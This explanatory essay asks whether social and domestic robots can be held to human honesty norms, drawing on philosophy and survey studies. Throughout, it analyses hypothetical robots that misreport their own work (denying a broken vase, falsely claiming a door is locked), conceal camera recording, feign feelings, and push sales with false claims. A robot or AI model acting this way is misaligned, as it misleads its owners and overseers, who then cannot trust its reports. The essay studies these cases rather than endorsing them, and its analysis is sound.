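# Can social and domestic robots be held to human norms of honesty?

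## What does honesty mean for a robot?

Social robots are physical robots built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Examples include Paro, a furry robotic seal that some care homes give to residents with dementia, and Pepper, a humanoid that leads exercise sessions for older people. Domestic robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, work in a home, whether or not they are sociable. Some robots are both, such as a talking vacuum cleaner or a humanoid housekeeper. Engineers have tried to build social robots since the 1990s, and this work has raised the question of honesty because much of it relies on giving machines human-like faces, voices and manners. A robot at home talks to people, hears them and often sees them. People expect anyone else in that position not to mislead them, and whether a robot can meet the same expectation depends partly on what counts as misleading.

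In 2025, the latest full year with figures, almost 34.2 million consumer robots were sold, 37% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly all consumer robots do chores. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports that domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer sales in 2024, while robots for care at home came to 536 units. (It put total consumer sales at 20.1 million, but the federation discourages comparing totals between reports because the sample of suppliers changes every year.) Humanoids remain a small market. The federation recorded about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, for commercial and professional use, and noted that humanoids often still need a person to control them remotely. Production is rising, however. Global Times (2026) reported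 a Chinese ministry official's figures of more than 40,000 humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026 and over 100,000 expected for the year, though it is unclear how many will end up in homes.

### Lying, misleading, concealing and not mentioning

Suppose a housekeeping robot breaks a vase while its owner is at work. She comes home and asks whether anything broke. If the robot answers "No", it is lying. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of lying as saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. Some philosophers think the intent is unnecessary, but the lies that matter in a household nearly always involve it.

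The robot could answer instead, "I washed the kitchen floor and put the shopping away." Every word is true, but the answer draws her attention away from the vase. Philosophers call this paltering, which means misleading someone with a true statement.

The robot could also bury the pieces at the bottom of the bin before she gets home, which is active concealment even though the robot says nothing. Or it could leave the pieces where they fell, in a room she seldom enters, and never tell her, which is only a failure to mention.

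*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* sets out the philosopher's view, which separates lies from deception and counts three things as deception: true statements that mislead, actions that convey a false impression, and deliberate withholding that misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. On this view, a robot that deliberately says nothing about a broken vase deceives its owner only if she draws a false conclusion from its silence. She may simply have no opinion about the vase. But if the robot sends her a list of breakages every evening and tonight's list is empty, she will conclude that nothing broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) holds that nobody can lie by omission, though silence can be a lie if the parties have agreed beforehand on what it signals. A robot's silence could therefore be a lie if it and its owner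 have agreed that no message means no damage.

So a rule that a robot must never say anything false would forbid the "No" and permit almost everything else. People are good at misleading others without breaking such a rule. *Sensitivity to communicative norms when deceiving without lying* presents a computational model of how someone should best hide the truth when they have to reveal something and cannot lie.

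### Deception as a broken norm

A definition that covers misleading truths as well as lies must depend on more than whether the words are true. The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell offered one in a 2017 book chapter, *White Lies on Silver Tongues*. They start from Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who argued that people in conversation rely on unstated rules, which he called maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe to be true (quality), give enough information and no more (quantity), keep to the point (relation) and be clear (manner). The remark about the kitchen floor misleads the owner because listeners count on speakers to follow these maxims. She asked about breakages, so she takes whatever she hears as a relevant and complete answer. Grice later came to think that quality was special. In a passage that the linguist Gunlogson quotes, he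 wrote that "False information is not an inferior kind of information; it is just not information."

Isaac and Bridewell call such rules standing norms, and they include others, such as politeness. These norms can conflict. *Reasoning About Deceit*, their short account of the idea, describes appropriate speech as whatever satisfies as many of the norms as possible, given how the speaker ranks them. A speaker deceives when an ulterior motive, meaning a goal from outside this set, outranks the norms. Their example is a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. If he knows the wheels are bad, he is lying. If he has no idea, he is bullshitting, which is the term philosophers use for talk without regard to truth. If the wheels are fine and he mentions them to keep the buyer from looking at the engine, he is paltering. All three are deceptive because he has put selling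 the car above the norms of honest talk.

*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) puts the idea in a form that a machine could use. It models each speaker as a store of beliefs and a store of goals, and treats Grice's maxim of quality as a goal, T, to utter a statement only if it is in the belief store. Every speaker has T by default, but any ordinary goal can override it. A goal that does so is called ulterior, even if the speaker is open about it. Isaac and Bridewell meant the model for a program that judges other speakers, but it works just as well for classifying a robot's own statements, provided that "belief" means only what the robot's records represent. Whether a robot has beliefs or intentions in any fuller sense is a separate dispute. On this reading, a robot that announces "The back door is locked" satisfies T only if its records represent the door as locked.

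| What the robot's records show | With an ulterior end | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The door is unlocked | Lying: it reports the job as done to avoid a complaint | Misspeaking: a software fault produces the wrong sentence |
| Nothing either way | Bullshit: it gives whatever answer will end the questioning | Ignorance: it passes on a guess |
| The door is locked | Paltering: the remark draws attention away from an open window | Sincere speech, or false belief if the lock sensor has failed |

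Politeness fits this scheme awkwardly. If a friend asks what you thought of his poem and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it, Isaac and Bridewell treat the evasion as within the expected standards of conversation, which seems right. But Bridewell and Isaac also discuss a man who tells his friend, a terrible singer, that he is the best, and they explain this as politeness overriding truthfulness. Politeness is one of their standing norms, so on a strict reading the man has no ulterior motive and his flattery is not deception, although they themselves call it a polite lie. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac used a looser sense of deception, which covered any act intended to misdirect or to induce a false belief, and he included compliments on a haircut. The difference matters more for a companion robot than for a friend, since the robot's maker could pass off many soothing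 falsehoods as good manners. It seems safer to call the kind lie a lie and to argue separately about whether a robot may tell it, as Isaac and Bridewell think it sometimes may.

### From speech to looks and movement

Much of what a home robot conveys is not speech. John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), keeps the broken norm and the ulterior end, and widens the range of signals. On his definition a robot deceives when all of the following hold:

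- it uses a signal, which may be a speech act or a human-like cue such as a look or a gesture;
- it does so in a way that violates the expectations people usually attach to that signal, most commonly because the signal is false or misleading;
- this serves some ulterior end, which may be the robot's own or that of a third party, such as its manufacturer.

Danaher widens the definition because of a case he takes from Kaminski and colleagues (2017). A robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a tactful person would, while a hidden camera keeps recording. The robot has said nothing, so a theory of speech acts has no statement to assess. But looking away implies, much as words could, that the robot has stopped watching. Writers on robot ethics call this misuse of human-like looks and behaviour "dishonest anthropomorphism". Danaher grants that Isaac and Bridewell's theory could be extended to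 body language, but he prefers to include body language in the definition from the start.

Danaher also leaves the deceiver's state of mind out of his definition of deception, although philosophers usually include it. Critics accuse robots of misleading people about whether they have intentions, beliefs and desires, among other things, so a definition that presupposed these would be confusing here. His definition requires only an "end", and even a simple algorithm has an output that it works towards. Danaher thinks it quite likely that the end behind a deceptive robot will often be its designers' or manufacturer's.

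In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that deception needs no intention. They focus on the person deceived, who can form false beliefs without anyone meaning her to, and locate the wrong in the harm that follows. Suppose a designer gives a robot vacuum cleaner round eyes because they look nice, and its owner comes to believe that it watches over her at night. This can be deception on the Sharkeys' view, but Danaher would count it as deception only if the eyes served some ulterior end. Selling more vacuums might be such an end, in which case his condition excludes little. If the worry is what happens to the owner, the Sharkeys' view is the better one. But honesty is a standard for conduct, and people do not ordinarily call someone dishonest over a misunderstanding that he neither sought nor profited from, so Danaher's condition is worth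 keeping for the question of honesty.

The part about expectations works well when a robot borrows a signal from human conduct, such as a gaze or a sigh. It is harder to apply to a blue light on a vacuum's lid, which has no settled meaning until the maker gives it one and owners learn it. Before then, it is difficult to say what would violate their expectations.

### Three kinds of robot deception

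Danaher sorts deception by what the signal is about. A robot vacuum with a camera, a speaker and a small screen that displays cartoon eyes can illustrate this.

In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. A cleaning robot does this if it announces that the carpet is full of allergens when it has detected none, and recommends the manufacturer's special cartridge. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that tempts a patient into unnecessary treatment. He sees nothing peculiar to robots in this kind of deception, so it is wrong for a robot whenever it would be wrong for a human.

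On another day the vacuum gets stuck under the sofa, whimpers, and says it is frightened. Nothing in the machine corresponds to fear, and the display is meant to make its owner grow attached to it and buy the next model. This is superficial state deception, where a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Danaher doubts that most displays of this sort are deceptive, but other ethicists reject his position.

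In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. For example, a robot vacuum might close its cartoon eyes in the evening, as if asleep, while its camera keeps filming the room for the manufacturer's marketing department. Danaher considers this the most troubling of the three kinds of deception and calls it betrayal.

He complains that critics conflate feigned states with hidden ones by calling both dishonest anthropomorphism. A robot can have either without the other, since the vacuum that whimpers may have no camera, and the one that films with its eyes shut may never have feigned a feeling.

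These categories describe what a deception is about and leave open how it is done. The vacuum could hide its filming with a lie ("My camera is off"), with a palter ("My camera helps me steer round your shoes") or by closing its eyes. It could also film and give no sign either way. Danaher's hidden state deception requires a deceptive signal, so silent filming does not count unless something about the robot suggests that it is not filming, such as a recording light that stays dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as disputed whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can aim at keeping people from true ones. If it must aim at creating false beliefs, a robot with an undisclosed camera could be perfectly honest, but few owners would be content with a robot that lacked candour.

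### Honesty, candour and accuracy

A robot is honest if it does not mislead people, accurate if what it says is correct, and candid if it volunteers information they have not asked for. Candour about the robot itself (what it is, what it can do, and what it is doing or about to do) is usually called disclosure.

An honest robot can be mistaken. A vacuum whose wheels slipped on a rug may report that it has cleaned under the bed, because its map shows that it did, while the dust is still there. The report is inaccurate but no more dishonest than a person's sincere error. The salesman's remark about the wheels, by contrast, is accurate but dishonest. Bridewell and Isaac note that a lie may call for a formal challenge, whereas a false belief calls for education. For a vacuum, the equivalent of education is repair, and the equivalent of a challenge is asking whose end the false report served.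 An error can also turn into deception. If the manufacturer learns that a worn sensor always reports a clean floor, and leaves the fault alone because the reports please customers, each new report is deceptive because it serves an ulterior end.

Honesty without candour is also common. In the Gizmodo interview, Bridewell mentioned Ash, the android in the film *Alien*, which does not lie to the crew about their mission but withholds information on the company's orders. A household robot could do the same on its maker's instructions without saying anything false.

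Candour must have limits, however. A vacuum that read out every sensor measurement would bury the one fact about the camera that its owner needed, which is the sort of failure Grice's maxim of quantity describes. A housekeeper that told each guest what it knew about the family would be intolerable. An owner can ask a robot never to mislead her without specifying anything more, but if she wants it to be candid, she must also decide what it should disclose, to whom, and when.

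## Can a robot owe anyone honesty, or only the people behind it?

A robot can owe its owner honesty only if it can have duties. Philosophers disagree about what that takes, but three conditions recur in their discussions: whoever has a duty must understand it, be able to follow or break it, and be able to answer for breaking it. Most writers think that present robots fall short. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) describes a near consensus that machines are not moral agents and that a human being is always responsible for what they do. If so, a robot that tells its owner "The back door is locked" when the door is open has not wronged her, though someone else may have.

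### Understanding, following and answering

A robot vacuum that plays a recorded sentence when its bin is full understands nothing about bins or honesty. The case is less clear for a robot that speaks through a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that such models partly understand many of the words they use. A blind person can partly grasp "red" through its links to other words, and a model might do the same. Many models now also process images and sound.

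Sparrow and Flenady set a higher bar. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom understanding a claim includes knowing what to do about it. In his example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running, so the child does not understand what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT can report that a red thing is not green but cannot stop at a red light. A home robot has a body and can do some of what they find missing. If it says the hob is hot and then keeps a plastic bowl away from it, it acts on what it said, which the two-year-old does not do.

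Honesty also requires some idea of what a listener will conclude, since a speaker can mislead with a true sentence. Williams and Bayne describe language models' reasoning about other minds as brittle at best, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

To be untruthful rather than faulty, a robot needs something that works like a belief and something else that can make it say the opposite. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire because its battery is flat, for example, is faulty but has not broken a norm. Isaac and Bridewell's truthfulness goal, T, which other goals can override, is one way to build such a robot. Language models may have acquired something similar without anyone building it in. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was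 true. Pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. Philosophers still dispute whether such states amount to beliefs, and the evidence for anything like intentions is weaker.

Answering for a breach is the hardest condition to meet. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that nobody can assert anything unless the people they deal with can sanction them. In Williams and Bayne's account of the argument, this means that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Some language models may meet the first two requirements, because people rate their answers during training and the ratings change how they answer later.

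The trouble is with the third. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The complaints change the thermometer, but they aren't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that current chatbots are in the same position, because there is little reason to think that they are conscious or care about anything. Schlangen (2025) put it more bluntly in a keynote talk: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment."

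Sparrow and Flenady think responsibility also requires the possibility of remorse. People recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies, but the two argue that a machine's body gives nobody a way to tell real remorse from a show of it. They admit this is controversial. Social robots have faces, but a maker can program one to look sorry after every complaint, so its expression is poor evidence of remorse.

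A robot can say it is sorry. In *Chatbot Apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) examine the charge that such apologies are bullshit. They argue that a serious apology requires linguistic agency to perform and moral agency to matter. An owner who has lost her silver because of an open door can have the robot repaired or send it back, but the robot has not answered to her for anything in either case.

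### Putting the duty on people

If robots cannot answer for what they say, the obvious alternative is to place every duty on people, as the UK's principles of robotics do. A group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted the principles in September 2010, at a retreat held by two research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the five rules with the group's commentary. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which command robots to protect and obey people, because it thought real rules should address the people who design, sell and use robots, not the robots themselves.

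Three of the rules bear on honesty:

- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The concern about deception came from the participants. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the government mainly wanted to counter people spreading fear of robots in the media.

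The group found the rule on deception the hardest to word. In its commentary, it worried that a manufacturer might exploit a person's attachment to a robot toy by claiming that the toy has needs which cost her or her family more money. The group was willing to allow such toys, and even the impression of intelligence, but it wanted anyone who owns or interacts with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*. It suggested a visible bar code or a register that specifies what the robot does.

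This is much less than people expect of one another. The rule covers what a robot is and perhaps what it is for, but hardly covers what it reports about the world. A vacuum that tells a healthy, well-informed adult that her clean carpet is full of allergens may still be perfectly open about being a machine. *Vulnerable users* (2017) questions whether the rule is correct about the nature of robots and their relationship with people. A manufactured artefact can also be someone's companion, but it does not follow that it can be responsible for anything, so the rule about responsible agents could survive this criticism.

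Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, defends the strongest version of the human-centred view, that a robot cannot, technically, deceive anyone. He argues that in robot deception a human deceives through the robot, and he compares the robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. The responsible person may be the producer, the distributor or the owner who deploys it, and the robot's complexity can make it hard to tell which. He also rejects the excuse that the robot's behaviour was unforeseeable, since somebody chose to build an unpredictable machine.

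That removes the maker's most convenient excuse, but it fits liability for harm better than it fits dishonesty. A company that sells a robot without properly testing its answers is careless and should perhaps pay for the burglary, but it has not lied to the woman whose door was open. Sætra can still call this deception because, like the Sharkeys, he looks at the effect on the person misled. Danaher's definition also requires an ulterior end, which carelessness alone does not supply.

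### Holding the robot itself to a standard

People often hold someone to a norm without blaming them for breaking it. Williams and Bayne give the example of a carer who tells a small child, "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". The child has done nothing wrong, and losing credibility does her no real harm. But the carer still judges her words by whether they are true, and she can learn from the correction. On this functional view, a norm of honesty applies to a robot if people can judge its signals by that norm and the robot can be made to conform to it, whether or not it can be blamed.

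It seems better to reserve honesty for machines that can represent one thing and signal another, and to say that people hold the self-cleaning thermometer to a standard of accuracy. Otherwise, an opponent will object that the thermometer has a norm of honesty too. Many home robots, including quite simple ones, could represent one thing and signal another.

Danaher leans towards the functional view and applies the same rules to people and robots in external state deception. He cites experiments in which people applied moral norms to robots, but notes that these show what people expect, not what they ought to expect. For companion robots he adds a duty of loyalty. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's notion of "thick" relations, such as friendship and family, whose members must protect one another's interests. A robot that is marketed as a companion, or comes to function as one, ought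 to be loyal to the person who shares her life with it. The manufacturer cannot excuse the robot's deceptions by claiming that the robot's real tie is to the company.

Danaher is less definite about who has this duty. He argues that the robots themselves ought to meet it, but also that designers and manufacturers must not shirk it. This is clear enough about how the robot should behave, but it leaves open who must make amends when the robot behaves otherwise.

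### Can a language model lie?

Lying requires assertion, so a machine that cannot assert cannot lie. The case that language models do assert is stronger than it may look. Williams and Bayne note that some models have the function of producing true or informative sentences, and that people use them for that reason. Models also seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. They defend and explain what they have said, and often retract it when someone shows that it is wrong. But there are doubts about whether models understand or believe what they say, and whether they can be sanctioned for it.

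Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the chatbot's words have meaning only within the fiction. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which, like toddlers, have only some of the features of a full asserter, or have them only partly. Green and Michel (2022), whom they quote, doubt that such a middle category makes sense, because they think an act either is an assertion or is not.

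Others think the problem lies with existing theories of assertion. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), sort these theories by whether they define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments it carries, and suggest making the concept less specific to humans so that it covers machines. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced such a revised theory or shown that it is better. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

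The owner may wonder why it matters to her whether the robot can assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the view that a machine's output could be called "quasi-assertion" if its lack of beliefs and intentions rules out real assertion. Those attitudes may play no part in how a listener learns from what she hears. An airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. By the same reasoning, a quasi-lie about the back door misleads the owner just as effectively as a real lie. The robot could also deceive her without being capable of assertion, since deception includes looks and gestures. But if it cannot assert, she loses someone who takes responsibility for the truth of what it says.

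### Whose ends do the signals serve?

Danaher suggests asking of any robot whose motives its signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play. Cyrano loves Roxane but writes letters for the better-looking Christian, who courts her with them. She falls in love with a man who does not exist and discovers too late that Cyrano wrote the letters.

It is usually easy to tell who is responsible for what a scripted robot says. Someone at the vacuum's manufacturer wrote or approved the line about allergens to sell cartridges, and the company is as responsible for it as for a false claim printed on the box. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. Nickel (2013), whom Williams and Bayne discuss, compares it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. The person behind the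 script can also be the owner. If she sets the robot to tell guests that its camera is off while it records them, she is lying to them, and the manufacturer may know nothing about it.

A remotely operated robot is closest to the play, because a hidden person is choosing the words. If the operator sees through the robot's camera that the back door is open but says it is locked, he is lying in the ordinary sense, and the robot is little more than a telephone. But operators usually have employers. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a proxy who reads from a script only conveys someone else's assertion, while one who is free to speak for his principal in his own words makes claims for which people can sanction him. An employer who has operators recite "I am fully autonomous" is the main author of that lie, although an operator who knows what he is reading shares in it.

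A robot's owner may not know that it has a human operator, so the operator can escape responsibility. The EPSRC group proposed a searchable online licence for every robot, listing its designer or manufacturer and the person who acquired it. The owner could not use this licence to find out who was operating the robot at a given time. The company that provides the operators would have to keep a record of that.

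When a language model runs the robot, nobody writes the sentences in advance. Suppose that such a robot tells its owner the back door is locked, and a burglar walks in. Who should answer for the false statement depends on how it came about:

- The maker may never have connected the lock sensor to the model, which filled the gap with a guess. The maker is then at fault.
- The model may tend to give welcome answers when it lacks information. The supplier that trained it then shares the fault, above all if it knew and did not warn the maker.
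- The maker may have instructed the model to keep customers calm at all costs. In that case the maker has deceived her, even though no employee composed the sentence.
- The owner may have switched off the lock sensor and forgotten about it, in which case some of the fault is hers.

The difficult case is one where everybody took reasonable care and the model still produced a falsehood. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a future Alexa that learns from its user. She tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Löhr argues that Amazon is not responsible, because it sold her a system that needs time to learn and its technicians find no defect. Yet a speaker owes the truth to the person he addresses. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, your friend can hold you to it. In the robot's case, nobody seems to owe the owner the truth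 in this way. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

A company can warn customers that its robot makes mistakes, but that doesn't settle which mistakes they must put up with, so the warning alone shouldn't excuse the company. Sparrow and Flenady offer a better starting point, which is that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human being vouches for it. Nobody has to vouch for each sentence separately. For example, a company that advertises a robot for checking the doors at night has vouched for what the robot says about doors.

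Williams and Bayne find the proxy account implausible for general-purpose chatbots, since nobody has endorsed their output in advance. They contrast this with a case from Green and Michel, in which a police department endorses the traffic fines that its AI system issues. A housekeeping robot resembles the fines system when it reports on its chores, and a general chatbot when it talks about the French Revolution. The further a conversation strays from what the maker sold the robot to do, the harder it is to find anyone who has vouched for what the robot says. Where nobody has, Sparrow and Flenady warn against simply assigning responsibility to someone, because it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they could not check.

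The Cyrano question is also harder to answer for a language model. A wrong guess about the door may serve nobody's ends, in which case it is an error. But Sætra observes that designers often further their own goals by building social robots to please people, so a comforting falsehood may serve the company even if no employee chose it. Danaher also allows that a very sophisticated robot might learn to deceive in pursuit of its own goal. Sætra would still blame whoever built or deployed the robot. On the functional view, the robot itself would have been dishonest, even if only people could make amends.

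### A duty or a design requirement

"The robot ought to be honest" can mean that the robot has a duty to be honest, as a human housekeeper would. It can also set a requirement for the product, as "the ladder ought to hold an adult" does, in which case people have the duty to meet it.

A housekeeper who lies has done wrong and owes her employer an explanation, whereas a ladder that breaks is defective, and the people to question are those who made, sold or misused it. Talk of a robot's duty to be honest would benefit its maker if the public accepted "the robot lied to you" and looked no further for who was responsible. If honesty is instead a design requirement, saying that the robot lied means admitting that the product failed, whether or not the law gives the owner a claim.

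A design requirement can also differ in content from a person's duty of honesty. A housekeeper who lies one time in 100 because it suits her has failed in her duty. An engineer has to work with error rates, and may reasonably accept a few false reports about the door, provided that the maker states the rate and has not arranged the errors to help sales. A design requirement can also be stricter than human custom. It could forbid a robot to tell the polite falsehoods that people allow one another, and nobody would have to show that the robot deserved such treatment.

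Duties of honesty also differ from most product requirements in that the person owed the truth can often waive the duty. An owner might tell her robot not to mention what her birthday present cost. If honesty is a requirement on the product, the designer has to decide in advance which such requests the robot will accept, and whether the owner may also waive the duty on behalf of her guests.

For present robots, it is more defensible to read honesty norms as a requirement on their design, because only the people behind them can be held responsible for a breach. But meeting that requirement does not replace those people's own duty to be honest. A company could build a robot that never says anything false or misleading and still lie to its customers about what happens to the robot's recordings.

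## Do people judge a robot's deception as they judge a person's?

A robot's owner may blame it for lying to her, whatever philosophers conclude about its duties. Researchers usually study such judgments by asking people online to read a short story about a robot and rate what it does. A few of these studies are about deception, but many more are about life-and-death choices. The latter are less directly relevant to honesty, though they include more comparisons between robots and humans.

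### Three stories about deceptive robots

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, wrote one story for each of the three kinds of deception that Danaher distinguishes. They recruited 507 people online and kept 498 after screening. Each person read one story:

- In the story about external state deception, a robot helps Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago and that hearing this may bring back painful memories, so it tells her that he will be home soon.
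- In the story about hidden state deception, Alex rents a house through a home-sharing app, in an area with a recent string of robberies. A robot housekeeper cleans the house and gives no sign that it can do anything else. Alex does not know that it records video as it works.
- In the story about superficial state deception, researchers put a robot in a home goods store to see how the staff adjust to it. While it helps a worker called Anita carry a couch, it says "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", although it has no feelings. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help instead.

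Readers rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive they found it. They also said how they would justify the behaviour and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| | Lie to Maria | Filming of Alex | Claim of soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Mean approval (-100 to +100) | +22.7 | -74.6 | -39.3 |
| Standard deviation of approval | 59.4 | 47.2 | 56.8 |
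| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Deceptive? Yes / no / not sure | 93 / 38 / 38 | 117 / 12 / 32 | 92 / 36 / 38 |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 98 | 38 | 45 |
| Said it was not justifiable | 10 | 58 | 38 |
| Named no deceiver besides the robot | 132 | 32 | 123 |

(The groups add up to 496, two short of the stated sample.)

Readers found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the claim of soreness, but on average they rated their approval of the lie 62 points higher. People can evidently call something deceptive without condemning it. Differences between the stories accounted for 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% in rated deceptiveness.

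Readers also disagreed a good deal about the lie to Maria. The mean rating was +22.7, but the standard deviation was nearly 60 points, so some readers must have disapproved, and probably many did.

Most justifications appealed to a goal that people might rank above honesty. For the lie to Maria, 64 readers mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. For the filming, 23 mentioned robberies or safety and 15 thought the video might be used to check the cleaning. Nearly everyone who justified the claim of soreness said that the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. But the question was "How would you justify what the robot did?", which prompts even a disapproving reader to think of an excuse. The counts are therefore better evidence of which excuses came to mind than of how many people accepted them. The filming story practically supplied an excuse by mentioning robberies,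 and 58 readers still said that the robot's behaviour was not justifiable.

Rosero and colleagues expected more people to be unsure about the claim of soreness, because ethicists disagree about whether feigned states are deceptive at all. But almost the same number of readers were unsure about each of the three stories.

The response to the filming does not easily fit Danaher's definition, which requires a deceptive signal. The housekeeper never says it has no camera, and it does not close its eyes or look away, yet 117 of 161 readers called its behaviour deceptive. They may count plain concealment as deception, or they may think a robot's role as a housekeeper implies that it is only there to clean. Rosero and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and connect it with Danaher's idea of betrayal.

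### What the three stories leave open

None of the stories has a human deceiver. A human carer who told Maria the same lie might also have received +22.7, or a much higher or lower score. So the experiment shows how people rank three acts by robots, but not whether they hold robots to a human standard.

The study also cannot show that the kind of deception produced the ranking, because each kind appears in only one story and the stories differ in other ways. The lie is told in a patient's home and is meant to protect her. The filming takes place in a rented house and has no obvious benefit for the guest. The robot that claims to be sore does so at work, and another employee ends up carrying the couch. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend writing several stories for each kind of deception. If Maria's robot lied to sell her a subscription, or secretly filmed her so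 that a nurse could see if she fell, the lie might get the lower rating.

There is also some doubt about what people were rating. When Rosero and colleagues asked the 161 readers of the filming story which behaviour they had been thinking about, only 97 explicitly named the recording.

Reading about a robot is also different from living with one. The readers rated their own experience with robots at 24.5 out of 100 on average, and the stories stated what each robot was hiding or faking. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a longitudinal field study, asked older adults who had spent time with an emotionally expressive robot whether they found it emotionally deceptive. Only 21% did, whereas 55% of Rosero's readers called the claim of soreness deceptive. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the field researchers had deliberately kept the emotional deception mild. Everyone who found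 their robot deceptive was moderately or highly attached to it, which suggests that attachment does not always stop people from noticing the pretence.

### The same lie from a human and a robot

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) directly compared a human liar with a robot. He recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that Ken was an advanced robot "driven by artificial intelligence" and able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel.

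In half the versions she is in her office, so Ken's statement is false. In the other half she has gone out without his knowledge, so it happens to be true. Ken lies in both cases under the standard definition of lying.

When the statement was false, 92% of readers said the human had lied, and 92% said the robot had. When it was accidentally true, the figures were 75% for the human and 64% for the robot. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 70 readers for each version, Kneer could easily have missed a real one. Readers of the accidentally true version were significantly more likely to say that the human had intended to deceive than that the robot had. On a seven-point scale of blame, he found no significant difference between the human and the robot in either version.

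This is the best evidence so far that people apply their ordinary concept of lying to robots, though part of the result may come from the story's wording. The story says that Ken "thinks" the manager is in her office, so readers did not have to decide whether a robot can think. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments that suggest such words matter. When the stories described a robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the stories left out those terms and the question about responsibility was clarified, people instead gave robots more praise and attributed more intention to them when the consequences were good.

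People agree less when they consider a particular machine. *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023) asked participants what NAO, a humanoid robot, can do. In a small control group, 56% thought it could lie and 44% thought it could pretend. Lying seems to require the ability to pretend, so some of those who said NAO could lie may have meant only that it could say something false.

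An experiment with a real robot also suggests that people can mistake a robot's error for a lie. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 students each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid called Robovie. At the end, Robovie wrongly scored the student's scavenger hunt and refused to award a $20 prize. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), 65% of the students thought Robovie was at least partly to blame, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that they held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine. The Live Science reporter also wrote that the robot "lied", although the researchers describe only an incorrect assessment. A home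 robot that makes an honest mistake may also be accused of lying if the mistake costs its owner money.

### Where people judge robots differently

Other research has found that people judge robots by different norms. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in total. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. People expected the robot more strongly than the human to divert the train, and they blamed it more if it did not.

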